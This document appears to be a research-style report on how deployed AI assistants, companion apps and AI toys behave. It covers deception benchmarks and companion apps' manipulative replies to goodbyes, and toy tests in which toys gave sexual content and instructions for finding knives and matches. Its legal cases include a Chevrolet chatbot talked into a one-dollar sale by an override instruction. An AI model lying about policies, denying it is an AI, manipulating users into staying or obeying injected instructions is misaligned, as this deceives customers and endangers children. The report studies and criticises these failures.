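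The most common lie was an invented policy, such as a rule against refunding opened packages. The models told trusting and suspicious customers about the same number of lies, but trusting customers caught fewer of them. When the models that lied most often had only the business goal, 18% of their lies succeeded with the least trusting customer and 58% with the most trusting. The researchers set how trusting each simulated customer was, so these figures can't predict how often real people would be fooled.

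### Denying being an AI

A model that refuses to lie about money may still hide that it is an AI. For *RealityTest* (2026), a benchmark from the UK AI Security Institute, researchers asked roughly 750 people what they would say to find out whether they were talking to a machine. People asked directly in only 31% of the responses. The researchers then put these direct questions to 17 text models and six speech models playing roles such as a bank's customer service agent or a companion.

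The prompts for these roles did not tell the models whether to disclose that they were AI. Disclosure rates ranged from 8% to 92% for text models and from 10% to 57% for speech models. When the researchers added the sentence "Never say you are AI" to the prompts for the three best models of each kind, disclosure fell to between 3% and 27%. Claude Opus 4.6 disclosed close to 90% of the time without any role and less than 5% with the ban. The researchers counted evasive answers as failures to disclose, so a failure was not always a claim to be human.

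*Disclosure By Design* (2026) reports even lower rates. Every text model tested disclosed that it was an AI less than 1.5% of the time when explicitly instructed to hide this. Giving a model only a woman's name and age cut the rate from almost 100% to under 50% in most text models. A company can therefore unintentionally make its assistant less likely to disclose that it is an AI by giving it a human persona.

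The ban is realistic, since Lin and colleagues found a very similar sentence in a commercial product's prompt. The toy rabbit's instruction never to mention that it is a computer program is also similar. That instruction does no harm in a game of make-believe, but a child who sincerely asks whether Clover is alive would probably get the same answer.

### How companion apps respond to a goodbye

De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, tested companion apps that people already use. They first checked whether users say goodbye to chatbots. Across three sets totaling 25,658 real conversations, the share containing a farewell ranged from 11.5% to 23.2% and was higher in longer conversations.

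The researchers then collected 1,200 replies to farewells, 200 from each of six apps. OpenAI's GPT-4o played the user for four exchanges, and then the researchers sent a goodbye from a prepared list. Only the apps and their replies were real, although the paper's abstract describes these as "real farewells". Two of the researchers classified the replies, counting one as manipulative if, for instance, it made the user feel guilty, hinted at something the user would miss, or described physically holding the user back.

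The overall share was 37.4%, or 374 of 1,000 replies from five of the apps. PolyBuzz had the highest share at 59%, followed by Talkie at 57%, Replika at 31%, Character.ai at 26.5% and Chai at 13.5%. The sixth app, a wellness product called Flourish, had none, and including it lowers the overall share to 31%.

The audit can't show who caused these replies. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.ai, the researchers chose popular characters at random, and users create many of the characters on such platforms. Some of the pleading may come from those users' instructions or from the model's training on fiction. Some may also be deliberate on the company's part, as with the leaked companion prompt that forbids ending a conversation. But an app company can test how its characters respond to goodbyes as easily as the researchers did, and Flourish shows that a companion app can do without the pleading.

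To measure the effect on users, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 adults chat with an AI companion for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. The chatbot gave one of six replies, and participants could leave at once or keep talking for up to ten more minutes.

| Reply to the goodbye | Average time stayed | Average messages sent |
|---|---|---|
| A friendly farewell | 16 seconds | 0.2 |
| A plea that it exists only for the user | 42 seconds | 0.9 |
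| A complaint that the user is leaving so soon | 43 seconds | 1.0 |
| A demand for an answer | 55 seconds | 1.5 |
| Grabbing the user's arm, in words | 63 seconds | 1.6 |
| A hint that it has one more thing to say | 98 seconds | 3.6 |

People stayed about six times as long after the hint as after the friendly farewell. The paper's claim of up to 14 times more engagement doesn't refer to time, and fits the number of messages better. The hint worked by making people curious, and several of the other replies made them angry; participants did not stay for enjoyment. Of the people who kept writing after a manipulative reply, about three quarters repeated that they wanted to leave. Many answered politely, though they knew they were talking to a machine.

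An extra minute and a half is not much, and a paid participant has less reason to hurry than someone who has to be somewhere. But a companion app can repeat the hint every night. In a further experiment, the hint worked equally well after five minutes of conversation and after 15, so it doesn't depend on a long relationship.

Companies have little commercial reason to avoid the hint. De Freitas and colleagues showed another 1,137 people the same replies and asked whether they would stop using the app, criticize it to others or hold the company liable. The needy plea and the grabbed arm made people markedly more hostile on every question. The hint, which had kept people longest, did no measurable damage to the company compared with a neutral goodbye. A product team that measured both how long people stayed and how much they complained could therefore choose the most effective manipulation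 without seeing a problem in its data.

### Persona and context lines

Giving a model a character can also change its answers on subjects the character description doesn't mention. *AI Identity Disclosure Under Professional Personas* (2025) analyzes 19,200 responses from 16 open-weight models. Some models playing doctors described medical school and surgical training when asked how they had acquired their knowledge. A model's honesty in one profession poorly predicted its honesty in another, so a company that tests a model as a financial adviser learns little about how honest it will be as a nurse.

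Personas can also affect how well a model does its work. *From Biased Chatbots to Biased Agents* (2026) tested AI agents on tasks such as making purchases and managing databases, using 23 personas that specified a gender, origin, religion or profession. Some personas measurably worsened the agents' performance, at times in ways that matched social stereotypes. The results may not apply to nonhuman characters, but a company that gives its shopping assistant a nationality has reason to test it again.

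A customer's apparent wealth also affects what models recommend. In the flight experiment, Wu and colleagues varied the user's job and circumstances without stating an income. Models recommended the expensive sponsored flight 64% of the time to users who seemed well off and 49% of the time to those who seemed poor. The extra cost hurts a rich traveler less, which could justify the difference, though no user had asked to pay double. That defense also doesn't fit the booking test, where some models promoted sponsored offers more often to poorer customers. When prompted to reason first, Llama 4 Maverick interrupted poorer customers with a sponsored offer 53% of the time and richer ones 31%.

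Those details were in the user's own message. A company that stores notes about its customers and adds them to each request could produce the same effect even if the customer didn't mention them. Neumann and colleagues cite earlier research that found bias both when system prompts assigned the model a role and when they described the user.

Telling a model to be fair may not remove its bias. Wu and colleagues cite hiring studies in which simple instructions against bias seemed to work in controlled tests, but adding realistic details brought the bias back.

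### Protective rules in long conversations

To protect its users, a company needs the model to follow a rule even when the user asks for something else. *IH-Benchmark* (2026) tests 32 models on such conflicts. On average, they followed the system prompt's rule 86% of the time when the user openly challenged it and 83% when the user asked for an ordinary-looking task that would break it. Children's requests are mostly of the second kind, because a child who asks for a scary story doesn't know there is a rule about them.

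Models did worse when the conflicting instruction came from outside the conversation, such as in a software tool's output, sticking to the user's task only about 70% of the time. A shopping assistant that reads sellers' web pages faces a similar problem, even though OpenAI's rules give text on such pages no authority by default.

These rates don't show whether a rule weakens as a conversation goes on. Tests of some toys and OpenAI's warning about long conversations suggest that it can, but controlled evidence is scarce. *RealityTest* compared conversations in which the model was asked whether it was an AI after 0, 5, 10 or 20 turns. Length had no consistent effect. The same model could become much more open, become much less open or stay the same, depending on the topic.

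That result concerns a model's honesty about itself, not whether it follows a company's rules about matches or secrets, and another AI model wrote the users' messages. Twenty turns is also short for a toy, since a talkative child could quickly exceed that. A toy company can't work out a safe session length from this evidence and would have to run long test conversations with its own product.

### Why small failure rates matter

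A toy that gives suitable replies 99.8% of the time sounds safe. Suppose the other 0.2% are unsuitable and a child hears 50 replies a day, or 1,500 in 30 days. The chance that all 1,500 are suitable is 0.998 multiplied by itself 1,500 times, which is about 5%. The chance of at least one unsuitable reply is therefore:

1 − 0.998^1500 ≈ 95%

Suppose 0.2% of a toy's replies are unsuitable, a rate chosen for illustration and not measured for any toy. If 10,000 children own the toy and together hear 500,000 replies a day, about 1,000 of those replies would be unsuitable. The average child would hear three unsuitable replies in 30 days.

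The 95% also assumes that one bad reply doesn't make another more or less likely. But failures may cluster, for example in long conversations where the model has drifted from its instructions. If they came in runs of ten, the total across all toys would still be about 1,000 a day, but only around 26% of children would hear any in a month, and each of those would hear at least ten. The children affected would probably be those who talk to the toy longest, including some who are lonely or very attached to it.

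Clustering also makes failures harder to find. If failures are independent, a company that gets 1,500 suitable replies in a row can be fairly confident that the failure rate is below 0.2%, because a toy with that rate would pass this test only 5% of the time. But if failures happen mainly late in long conversations, 1,500 replies from short ones are weak evidence of a low rate. KnownLieBench has at most 192 scored conversations per model in each version, so even GPT-5.5's perfect record can't rule out a failure rate of 1%.

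The severity of bad replies matters as much as their number. It may be acceptable for a product to give a thousand mildly rude answers a day but not to tell even one user where to find the matches.

### What the laboratory leaves out

Most of these experiments used prompts invented by researchers, and a commercial prompt may contain other rules that strengthen or weaken the one being tested. The experiments also left out the filters that a finished product may have. A filter that caught nine in ten unsuitable replies would reduce the toys' 1,000 a day to 100. But filters mostly screen for harmful content, which a sponsored recommendation or a wistful goodbye does not contain. A company that ordered such behavior would also have no reason to filter it out.

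Labs replace models quickly, which makes results hard to check. Maier and colleagues could access only two of the four OpenAI models they wanted to retest. In the retest, GPT-4o recommended the sponsored flight 45% of the time, compared with about 71% in the original study. They suspect that OpenAI had changed the model in the meantime. Newer models are also not always more honest. In KnownLieBench, Gemini 3.5 Flash lied at least twice as often as the older Gemini 2.5 Flash when given a business goal.

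Many of the studies also used AI models to judge the replies or play the customer. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* warns that AI judges have known biases and that simulated users are unreliable stand-ins for people. Small technical choices can matter just as much. In Maier and colleagues' first attempt, the judging model had too little room to finish its answers, and they measured a sponsored recommendation rate of 4.7%, while the original results implied about 65%.

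Testing finished products avoids some of these problems but creates others. Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues (2026), in *If I Had to Buy Just ONE*, collected 1,536 answers to shopping questions from ChatGPT, Gemini and Google Search. ChatGPT stated a personal preference in 79% of the answers that recommended products, compared with 7% for Gemini. However, the recommended products often changed when the researchers repeated a question. They advise auditors to repeat each question and to test under the conditions consumers encounter.

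## What testers found in AI toys on sale

Since late 2025, consumer groups, campaigners and journalists have been buying AI toys and recording how the toys answer questions about knives, sex, drugs and death. They test the finished product, so the results reflect all its parts working together, including the speech recognition, system prompt, model and any filters. In the tests reported in the most detail, all the testers were adults.

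### PIRG's first four toys

For PIRG's November 2025 report, Murray and colleagues bought four toys costing between $97 and $199. The cheapest, a plastic robot called Robot MINI, said only "Hello my buddy, I'm so glad to see you" and could not stay connected to the internet long enough for them to test it.

The researchers asked Curio's toy rocket Grok, the Miko 3 robot and FoloToy's teddy bear Kumma where to find guns, knives, matches, pills and plastic bags. They also raised sex, drugs, violence and religion, in short exchanges and in conversations lasting ten minutes to an hour. They set the user's age to 5 on Grok and Miko 3, but Kumma had no age setting.

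| | Grok (Curio) | Miko 3 | Kumma (FoloToy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertised age | 3 to 12 | 5 to 10 | None given |
| Dangerous objects it helped to find | Plastic bags | Plastic bags, matches | Plastic bags, matches, knives, pills |
| Sex, drugs and violence in short exchanges | Usually changed the subject | Usually suggested asking a grown-up | Gave some information, then changed the subject |
| The same topics in long conversations | Kept to its limits | Forgot earlier prompts, so no long conversation developed | Discussed sex in explicit detail |
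| When the user wanted to leave | Sometimes objected | Sometimes objected | Said goodbye |
| When it recorded | Whenever it was on | After hearing its name | While someone pressed its paw |
| What parents could see afterwards | Full transcripts | A summary of activities | Nothing |

No toy did best on everything. Kumma had the weakest limits on content, but it let the user leave and had the safest microphone. Grok had the strongest limits on content, but it recorded everything said nearby and several times joined conversations between the researchers. A single safety score would hide these differences, and parents who worry most about eavesdropping might rank the toys differently from those who worry most about sexual content.

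Kumma ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o by default. In short exchanges, its answers were often defensible. When a researcher asked what cocaine was, it said cocaine was a harmful drug and suggested talking about something fun, an answer many parents of a ten-year-old would accept. Its answers were much worse in long conversations. In one, the researchers talked about the cartoon Peppa Pig and innocent things to do on a date, then mentioned a sexual term. Kumma explained the term, gave examples and asked which one the user would like to explore. In other conversations, it described sexual practices at length and brought up ones the researchers hadn't mentioned.

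Murray and colleagues concede that a child would be unlikely to ask these questions in the same way. But a child can repeat a word picked up from an older brother without knowing what it means, and a toy that responds to one such word with a long explanation needs very little prompting. Kumma made this worse by asking what the child would like to explore next, a question that suits a story about pirates but not a conversation about sex.

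Kumma also told the researchers that knives are usually in a kitchen drawer or a knife block, and that they should ask an adult for help. Most four-year-olds already know where the knives are, so that answer tells them little. Its instructions for lighting a match were more serious, because they taught a skill. Kumma gave them while running on a model from the French lab Mistral, which owners could choose instead of OpenAI's. It called the user "little buddy", compared blowing out the match to blowing out a birthday candle, and warned against playing with matches alone. The model had followed the instruction to sound like a friendly bear, so a toymaker who checked only whether the character was convincing might have approved of the reply.

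Some of Miko 3's failures began when it misheard the user. It sometimes heard "Hey Miko" as "CS:GO", the short name of a shooting game for players aged 17 and over. When a researcher said "Hey Miko, dance", the robot explained a dance move from the game. This also happened with the user's age set to 5, and one researcher still had the problem after training the robot to recognize his voice.

Miko 3 also gave children reasons to keep coming back. For each day of use, it awarded "gems" that a child could exchange for stickers. After each reply, it showed four suggestions for what to do next, and the last was sometimes a program that required a paid subscription, even if the family didn't have one. When a researcher told the robot that he wanted to play with his friends, it started a nursery-rhyme video. Miko may have designed this to keep children from leaving, or the robot may have taken "play"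 as a command to play something.

Its reports to parents were also unreliable. The app recorded 19 minutes of use in a week when the researchers used the robot for more than an hour.

### Two more tests that winter

PIRG's December 2025 follow-up, "AI Comes to Playtime", added Alilo's Smart AI Bunny. One conversation started with Peppa Pig and *The Lion King* and reached explicit sexual material within about 20 minutes. *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids* quotes PIRG's warning that such toys "won't typically respond the same way twice". A parent who tries a toy for an evening and hears nothing wrong therefore knows only a little about what it might say later.

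In January 2026, Common Sense Media published its assessment of the AI toys Miko 3, Bondu and Grem, a plush alien from Curio. Its researchers used accounts with stated ages from 6 to 13. They asked prepared questions to test particular situations and also played with the toys freely. They judged 27% of the toys' outputs unsuitable for children, including content about self-harm and drugs, risky advice and unsafe roleplay.

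The toys handled some things well. When a tester stated an obvious stereotype, they often replied that it wasn't true and that people should be kind to everyone. They could also tell a joke or imitate a lion when they understood the request. Common Sense Media still advised parents not to give AI toys to children aged 5 and under, and to be extremely cautious with those aged 6 to 12. That advice rests partly on concerns about attachment and privacy, which better filters alone would not resolve.

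PIRG and Common Sense Media both tested Miko 3. PIRG found it one of the more careful toys, but Common Sense Media's tester got it to suggest dangerous places to jump from. The groups asked different questions and used different age settings, Miko may have changed the software between the tests, and chance also plays a part in the results.

### Before Christmas 2026

PIRG tested seven toys for *Trouble in Toyland 2026*. Two of them, the $120 GoLabs AI Panda and Alilo's bunny, gave sexually explicit answers and told researchers where to find dangerous items, according to Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026). Their filters became less reliable as the conversations went on. Amazon, Walmart and Macy's pulled the toys that PIRG had flagged, according to Belsky's *AI toys marketed to kids can veer into explicit conversations* (2026).

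The panda gave a ten-point list of places to look for knives and a step-by-step guide to lighting a match. A ten-point list is the kind of answer a chatbot typically gives an adult reading a screen. GoLabs may have given the model few instructions about speaking to children, or the model may have stopped following them.

Alilo sells its bunny for children as young as 3 and charges $4.99 a month for the chatbot. When a researcher asked about plastic bags, the bunny listed several likely places and then invited the researcher to look, saying, "Let's try checking those spots." That invitation would be fine if a child had lost a shoe, and an instruction to be a cheerful playmate could well produce it.

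PIRG also found privacy problems. A year after the first test, Curio's Grok was still listening whenever it was on. The Kamomo, a robotic pet from Ropet, also listened whenever it was on, and it took photos of a researcher without warning. It did this even in "Minor Mode", which Ropet claims prevents the toy from taking new photos.

NBC News found a different kind of failure that month in the Contixo AI Pixie-Paw, a plush cat advertised as offering "safe roleplay" for children as young as three. *AI-Powered "Safe Roleplay" Plushie for Kids Pulled From Shelves* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that the cat gave testers graphic accounts of the genocide of the Rohingya in Myanmar and the Soviet massacre of Polish prisoners in the Second World War. These factual accounts would have been useful to an adult studying history, so the model seems to have answered as a general-purpose assistant should, but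 in a toy sold for young children. A filter that checks for encouragement of violence could let such answers through, because describing a massacre factually doesn't encourage violence.

Other toys in NBC's test switched from English to Mandarin without warning or had trouble spelling "apple". These faults aren't dangerous, but they matter to the many parents who buy an AI toy mainly to help their child learn.

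In Britain, the campaign group Alliance 4 Children had an adult speak to a plush bunny as a young child would. Mortimer (2026) reports in *UK Government, Amazon and eBay Investigate AI Chatbot Toy Bunny* that the toy gave sexual responses. The campaigners say it did so when asked innocent questions, which would be considerably worse than what happened in PIRG's test of Kumma, where the researchers introduced the sexual subject themselves. The bunny's seller also offered voice cloning, so a child could have heard such replies in a parent's voice.

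That bunny was one of at least 28 AI toys that campaigners found on sale in the UK with no evidence of safety testing. Companies may have tested the toys without publishing anything. The count also covers more than one kind of safety, so a toymaker may have checked that a bear's eyes can't come off without checking what the bear says.

Mortimer's *UK Government Urged to Pull AI Teddies From Shelves* (2026) describes a toy that repeated a tester's request for a child to jump off a balcony. The tester supplied the idea, so this is weak evidence that the toy would suggest it unprompted. But an older sibling could do the same as the tester, and a small child may take the suggestion more seriously from a favorite toy.

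The BBC asked a teddy bear for children aged three and up how babies are made. The bear replied, "I can't help with killing you", according to TechRadar's *AI teddy bears spark fresh 'Funzo' fears*. It had apparently misheard the question. A refusal is normally the safe choice, but this one was frightening. "Sorry, I didn't catch that" would have been better, and a toymaker would have to tell the model to give that reply when a question makes no sense. A company that tests its prompt by typing questions will not discover this problem, because typed questions don't go through the microphone.

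### Toys with related models

Comparing toys that use the same lab's models helps separate the deployer's influence from the lab's. Kumma ran on GPT-4o. Curio names OpenAI and the AI company Perplexity among the firms that may receive a child's data from its toy Grok, so Grok probably ran at least partly on an OpenAI model too. Yet the two toys behaved very differently in long conversations. Kumma went along with almost anything. Grok talked readily about Norse warriors dying gloriously in battle, but when a researcher asked whether they would have weapons, it steered the game back to make-believe.

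The two toys had different weaknesses, which suggests that OpenAI's training alone did not determine how they handled adult subjects, and that Curio's prompt or filters were better suited to children. FoloToy's published default prompt has no rules about sex or dangerous objects. If the Kumma bears on sale in 2025 had similar instructions, that would help explain their follow-up questions and weak limits.

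This comparison is the best evidence from toys that deployers' choices matter, but it was not controlled. Curio doesn't disclose which OpenAI model it uses, and that model may be newer than GPT-4o or handle only some of the conversation. The researchers also pressed Kumma especially hard on sex because it had given them kissing tips more readily than the other toys had, so Grok may have faced easier questions.

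Kumma's owner can change the model that runs the toy, which also makes it possible to compare different models in the same toy. Murray and colleagues report the detailed match instructions from Mistral's model and the sexual conversations from OpenAI's, so their examples don't compare the two on the same question. But they show that Kumma could give unsuitable answers with either model. A toymaker that responded to a scandal only by changing model suppliers might therefore still have much of the problem.

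In a proper experiment, testers would run Curio's and FoloToy's instructions on the same model, ask both versions the same questions in conversations of the same length, and then repeat the test on a second model. Either company could do this cheaply with its own instructions, and a lab could do it for every toymaker among its customers.

Miko 3's short memory also prevented the slow escalation that PIRG recorded with Kumma, though Miko may have kept the memory short only to save money. Toymakers that lengthen a toy's memory to make it a better friend would remove that protection, so they should repeat their tests.

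### What changed within a year

Daily Voice reports that in PIRG's 2026 tests, FoloToy's bear Kumma ended inappropriate conversations, even long ones. The National (2025) reported that FoloToy had changed the bear after an internal safety audit. OpenAI had also cut off FoloToy's access to its models by the time of the tests, so the bear may have been running on another model. The improvement could have come from new instructions, a new filter, a new model or some combination.

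Whatever the cause, a small toymaker's product improved greatly within a year. That is some evidence that companies can make talking toys behave well in long conversations, although a few successful test sessions don't show that Kumma will always stop in time.

Alilo had nearly the same opportunity to fix its toy. After PIRG's tests in 2025, its spokesperson told NBC News that the company was carrying out a rigorous review. In 2026 the bunny again gave sexually explicit answers, and PIRG called whatever fix Alilo had made "insufficient". Bad publicity was evidently not enough to make every company fix its product. FoloToy had also lost its supplier and suspended its sales, which may have given it more reason to act.

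Miko 3 showed a smaller improvement. Giella reports that PIRG found it protested less often when a user wanted to leave. The change could have come from a new instruction or a different model, and the cause affects whether the improvement will last. A behavior that disappears with one model can return with the next, while a written rule against begging the child to stay would at least give the company something to test each new model against.

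### Why 27% of replies and 4% of parents are compatible

Common Sense Media's testers judged 27% of the toys' outputs unsuitable, but only 4% of parents whose children use AI toys reported that the toy had said something inappropriate. The group concludes that the actual rate is much higher than parents report. That may be true, but these figures can't establish it, because the 27% is a share of outputs and the 4% is a share of parents.

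Suppose that 27% of replies in ordinary play really were unsuitable. A parent who listened to ten of them would almost certainly hear at least one:

1 − 0.73^10 ≈ 96%

The rate in ordinary play is probably far below the testers' 27%. If it were that high, most parents who sat with their child for a few minutes would have something to report. It is hard to believe that only 4% would do so, even if many rarely listen and some have lower standards than the testers. The testers asked about difficult subjects on purpose, while children presumably talk to toys mostly about things like dinosaurs, snacks and the toy's name.

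The parents' answers also don't show that 96% of children have heard nothing unsuitable. A third of the parents weren't sure, and those who said no can only have meant that they didn't know of anything. Miko 3 gives parents no transcript to check, and a three-year-old may not recognize a strange reply as strange, let alone mention it. As calculated earlier, a toy with only 0.2% unsuitable replies could still give one to nearly every child within a month, and few parents might know.

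The two figures also cover different children and toys. The poll asked parents of children aged 0 to 8 about whatever AI toy they had, while the testers used three particular toys with accounts for ages 6 to 13. The 4% also comes from few people. Depending on the child's age, 12% to 19% of the 1,004 parents polled owned an AI toy, or roughly 120 to 190 parents. If about as many children use the toys as own them, the 4% represents five to eight parents, and five more complaints would have roughly doubled it.

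### The limits of deliberate testing

Testers have good reason to ask leading questions. These find rare, dangerous answers faster than polite conversation does, and one recorded example is enough to disprove a promise like Miko's "No unsafe conversations". But the more skilfully testers search for failures, the less their results show about how often a child would come across one.

Adult testers also don't talk to toys the way children do. They know words that a five-year-old doesn't, and they persist with a subject after a child would lose interest, so their tests may exaggerate the danger of explicit conversations. They probably understate other dangers. Speech recognition generally works less well on young children's voices, so a toy would more often mishear a real four-year-old and answer a question the child didn't ask. Adults also can't reproduce what happens when a lonely child talks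 to the same toy every night for months. Harm from a toy that discourages the child from leaving or promises to keep secrets seems most likely in that situation.

The choice of toys also limits the results. The coalition that wrote to Amazon and eBay in November 2026 counted more than 50 AI toys on Amazon's US site alone, according to Daily Voice. PIRG's seven were not a random sample of them, so finding two bad toys doesn't mean that two sevenths of the market is bad. Consumer groups may choose popular toys, which could be better than average because their makers have more to lose, or toys that already look suspicious. Campaigners and journalists also have an incentive to report the most shocking reply, while toymakers have an incentive to call it a rare exception.

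Unlike a wooden train's lead content, an AI toy's behavior can change after a test, because the company may update the model or prompt. Kumma's 2025 results are now a poor guide to how it behaves, and its good results from 2026 could go out of date just as fast. Test reports would be more useful if they gave the date of each conversation and, where the company would disclose them, the versions of the model and prompt.

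To measure how often children hear unsuitable replies, researchers would have to record ordinary play in consenting families and have people rate a random sample of the replies without knowing which toy gave them. Some toymakers already have most of this material. Curio keeps transcripts of children's conversations with Grok for 90 days unless parents delete them sooner. With parents' permission, it could have independent reviewers assess a random sample and publish how often the replies were unsuitable, which outside testers can't calculate from a few hours with a toy.

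## Incidents and court cases in retail, customer service and companion apps

Consumer groups test AI toys for bad replies. Other failures become known because a customer lost money or a child died, and a court or tribunal may then have to decide who is responsible for what the AI did.

### Air Canada's refund chatbot

On November 11, 2022, Jake Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a last-minute flight to Toronto after his grandmother's death. He asked the site's chatbot about bereavement fares, which are reduced fares for such trips. According to Hong and Foster, in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149 (CanLII)*, the chatbot answered that customers could apply before the flight or within 90 days after it, and linked to the airline's page on bereavement travel. The policy on that page did not allow customers to claim the reduced fare after they had flown. Moffatt paid the full fare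 and applied for a partial refund six days later, without success.

Air Canada had published the rule but had not made sure that its chatbot gave the same answer. Business Law Today reports that the airline admitted the chatbot had used "misleading words", pointed to the link, and said it would update the chatbot. Moffatt took his claim to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims online.

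Air Canada argued that Moffatt could have found the correct information elsewhere on its website. It also argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal summarized the second argument as a claim that the chatbot was, "in effect", a separate legal entity, and news reports often attribute that wording to the airline. The tribunal called the argument "a remarkable submission" and answered that the chatbot was "still just a part of Air Canada's website".

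The legal claim was negligent misrepresentation. According to Mondaq, the tribunal had to find five things: that Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care, that the chatbot's statement was untrue or misleading, that the airline was negligent in making it, that Moffatt relied on it, and that he lost money as a result. The tribunal found all five and awarded him about C$650 in damages in February 2024. The link did not help the airline, because a customer has no reason to know that one part of a company's website is more accurate than another.

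The decision does not bind other courts. In a message to a mailing list for academic lawyers, titled *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, Hedley (2024) called it a low-level ruling that analyzed the problem rather superficially. Low (2024) replied that the important paragraphs were the one where the tribunal rejects the argument about the chatbot and the one where it notes that Air Canada relied on its contract terms without producing them. The tribunal therefore never had to decide whether a disclaimer like the ones retailers now use would have protected the airline.

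The airline's chatbot may well have been an older, scripted program with no system prompt. Moffatt's conversation with it took place before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the airline did not tell the tribunal how it worked. Lin and colleagues still cite the case as one that better instructions in the system prompt could have made less harmful. The tribunal's reasoning would apply to both scripted chatbots and those built on language models.

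### A $76,000 car for one dollar

In December 2023, a visitor to the website of a Chevrolet dealer in Watsonville, California, told its chatbot to agree with anything the customer said and to call every answer a legally binding offer. He then offered one dollar for a large SUV, and the chatbot agreed. Lin and colleagues put the SUV's price at $76,000 and attribute the failure to "missing behavioral constraints". The dealer apparently had no effective rule against negotiating prices or letting customers rewrite the chatbot's instructions.

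The visitor did not get the car, and no court ruled on the matter. He would have had a weak case, since he had dictated the terms himself and could hardly have believed that the dealer meant them. Moffatt's case is more worrying for a company that sells to the public, because he asked an honest question and got a plausible answer. A rule against discounts would have stopped the one-dollar sale. To prevent Moffatt's problem, a company has to check its chatbot's answers against its actual policies, and again whenever either changes.

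### An app that offered to pay for its mistakes

A Chinese court reached a different result in a case about a general-purpose AI app. In June 2025, a user asked the app about university admissions and received an incorrect campus address. The app stood by the address, "promised" to pay ¥100,000 if it was wrong, and invited the user to sue at the Hangzhou Internet Court. The user sued. According to Liang, a lawyer writing for the firm Gowling WLG, the court dismissed the claim in January 2026, and neither side appealed.

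Liang explains that Chinese courts now ask whether the company behind such an app was at fault. Negligent misrepresentation, the claim Moffatt won on, also requires fault, so the different outcomes more likely depended on what each company could reasonably have checked. An airline knows its own refund policy and can test a chatbot against it, whereas the operator of a general-purpose app can't verify every address users might ask for. A university whose own admissions assistant gave out the wrong address would be much closer to Air Canada's position.

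The two cases also suggest that a product team should review its AI's factual statements separately from the offers it makes on the company's behalf. The Hangzhou company did not have to pay the ¥100,000, but a shop whose assistant offers a customer a refund may find it harder to deny responsibility for the offer.

### Companies that wrote the harmful rule

Some failures follow from a company's written instructions. Lin and colleagues cite two examples from August 2025. Meta's leaked internal guidelines allowed its chatbot characters to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Exposed prompts for xAI's Grok told the model to play a "crazy conspiracist" who believed that a secret global cabal controls the world.

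Meta and xAI train their own models, so these were not cases of a small company misunderstanding a lab's technology. An adult who picks a conspiracy theorist persona from a menu may know that it is an act. Meta's guideline is harder to defend, because a child can't be expected to treat a chatbot's romantic attention as a game, and because people at the company had considered the question before writing the guideline.

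### Character.AI and its users' characters

Character.AI lets users create characters and talk to their own or other users' characters. The company has trained its own models and also used open ones from DeepSeek, Meta and others, so it has been both a lab and a deployer. In a Futurism article on the company's auction, Harrison Dupré (2026) writes that its founders spoke openly about wanting users to decide what the service was for. Futurism reports that the company always marketed the platform as safe for people aged 13 and over.

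This arrangement left much of the characters' behavior to whoever created them. Some characters presented themselves as therapists, and in a test by the US PIRG Education Fund and the Consumer Federation of America, one said that anything shared "stays just between you and me". Jones (2026), in *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data*, quotes the exchange from a court filing by state attorneys general. The promise was false because the company kept users' chats. Either the company had no rule against such promises or the rule did not work.

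In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued the company in Florida over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III. She alleged that the company had been negligent and that its chatbots had sexually and emotionally abused him. Other families also sued later. In a Texas case, parents alleged that a chatbot had encouraged their 17-year-old son to consider killing them because they limited his screen time.

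In May 2025, the judge let most of Garcia's claims go forward. She declined at that stage to accept the company's argument that the US Constitution's protection of free speech covered its chatbots' replies. She did not decide whether the company had caused the death. Lin and colleagues nevertheless state as fact that a companion chatbot without crisis detection "encouraged a suicidal teenager".

Character.AI changed its rules a year after Garcia sued. On October 29, 2025, it announced that it would bar users under 18 from open-ended conversations with its characters by November 25 and limit their time until then, as Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI to Ban Children From Talking to Its Chatbots* (2025) reports. It also planned a separate experience for under-18s. Restricting who can talk to the characters is simpler than making thousands of user-written characters safe for a 14-year-old,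 but it works only if the company can tell how old its users are. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025) describes questions about how the company would verify ages and about harms that an age limit would not prevent.

In January 2026, the parties agreed in principle to settle Garcia's suit and four related ones, according to OpenClassActions' *Character.AI & Google Settle Teen Chatbot Harm Lawsuits*. Google, which had close business ties to the company, was also a defendant. The terms are confidential, and a settlement is not an admission of wrongdoing. No court therefore decided which of the company's rules, if any, were inadequate. The same month, the Kentucky Attorney General (2026) sued the company and its founders, alleging that they marketed a dangerous product as harmless entertainment.

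### The sale of Character.AI

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on October 12, 2026. Harrison Dupré reports that the company had large legal bills but also spent more on running the platform than it earned. The bankruptcy is therefore weak evidence that lawsuits over chatbot behavior put companies out of business.

Character.AI's assets in bankruptcy included the chats and account data of about 21 million users, at least 2.1 million of them minors. State attorneys general objected that the company had promised users it would never sell their data (Constantin, 2026, *Character.AI 'promised users they would never sell' data, AGs say*). The company argued that its privacy policy already permitted the transfer. According to *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026), the Justice Department's bankruptcy supervisor, 39 states and Washington, D.C., asked for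 an independent ombudsman to advise the court on the data. On October 30, the judge encouraged the company to consider one but did not require it.

Character.ai named the winning bidders on December 2, in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). Smirks and Pangs Acquisition bid over $32 million for the platform, including the brand, the apps and the AI models. Disney bid $20 million for certain legal claims and a license to some of the intellectual property. Harrison Dupré's *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (2026) reports that Smirks and Pangs is backed by the investment firm Octave Advisors and was incorporated on November 13, less than three weeks before the auction. The court still has to approve the sales, and a hearing is scheduled for December 7 and 8.

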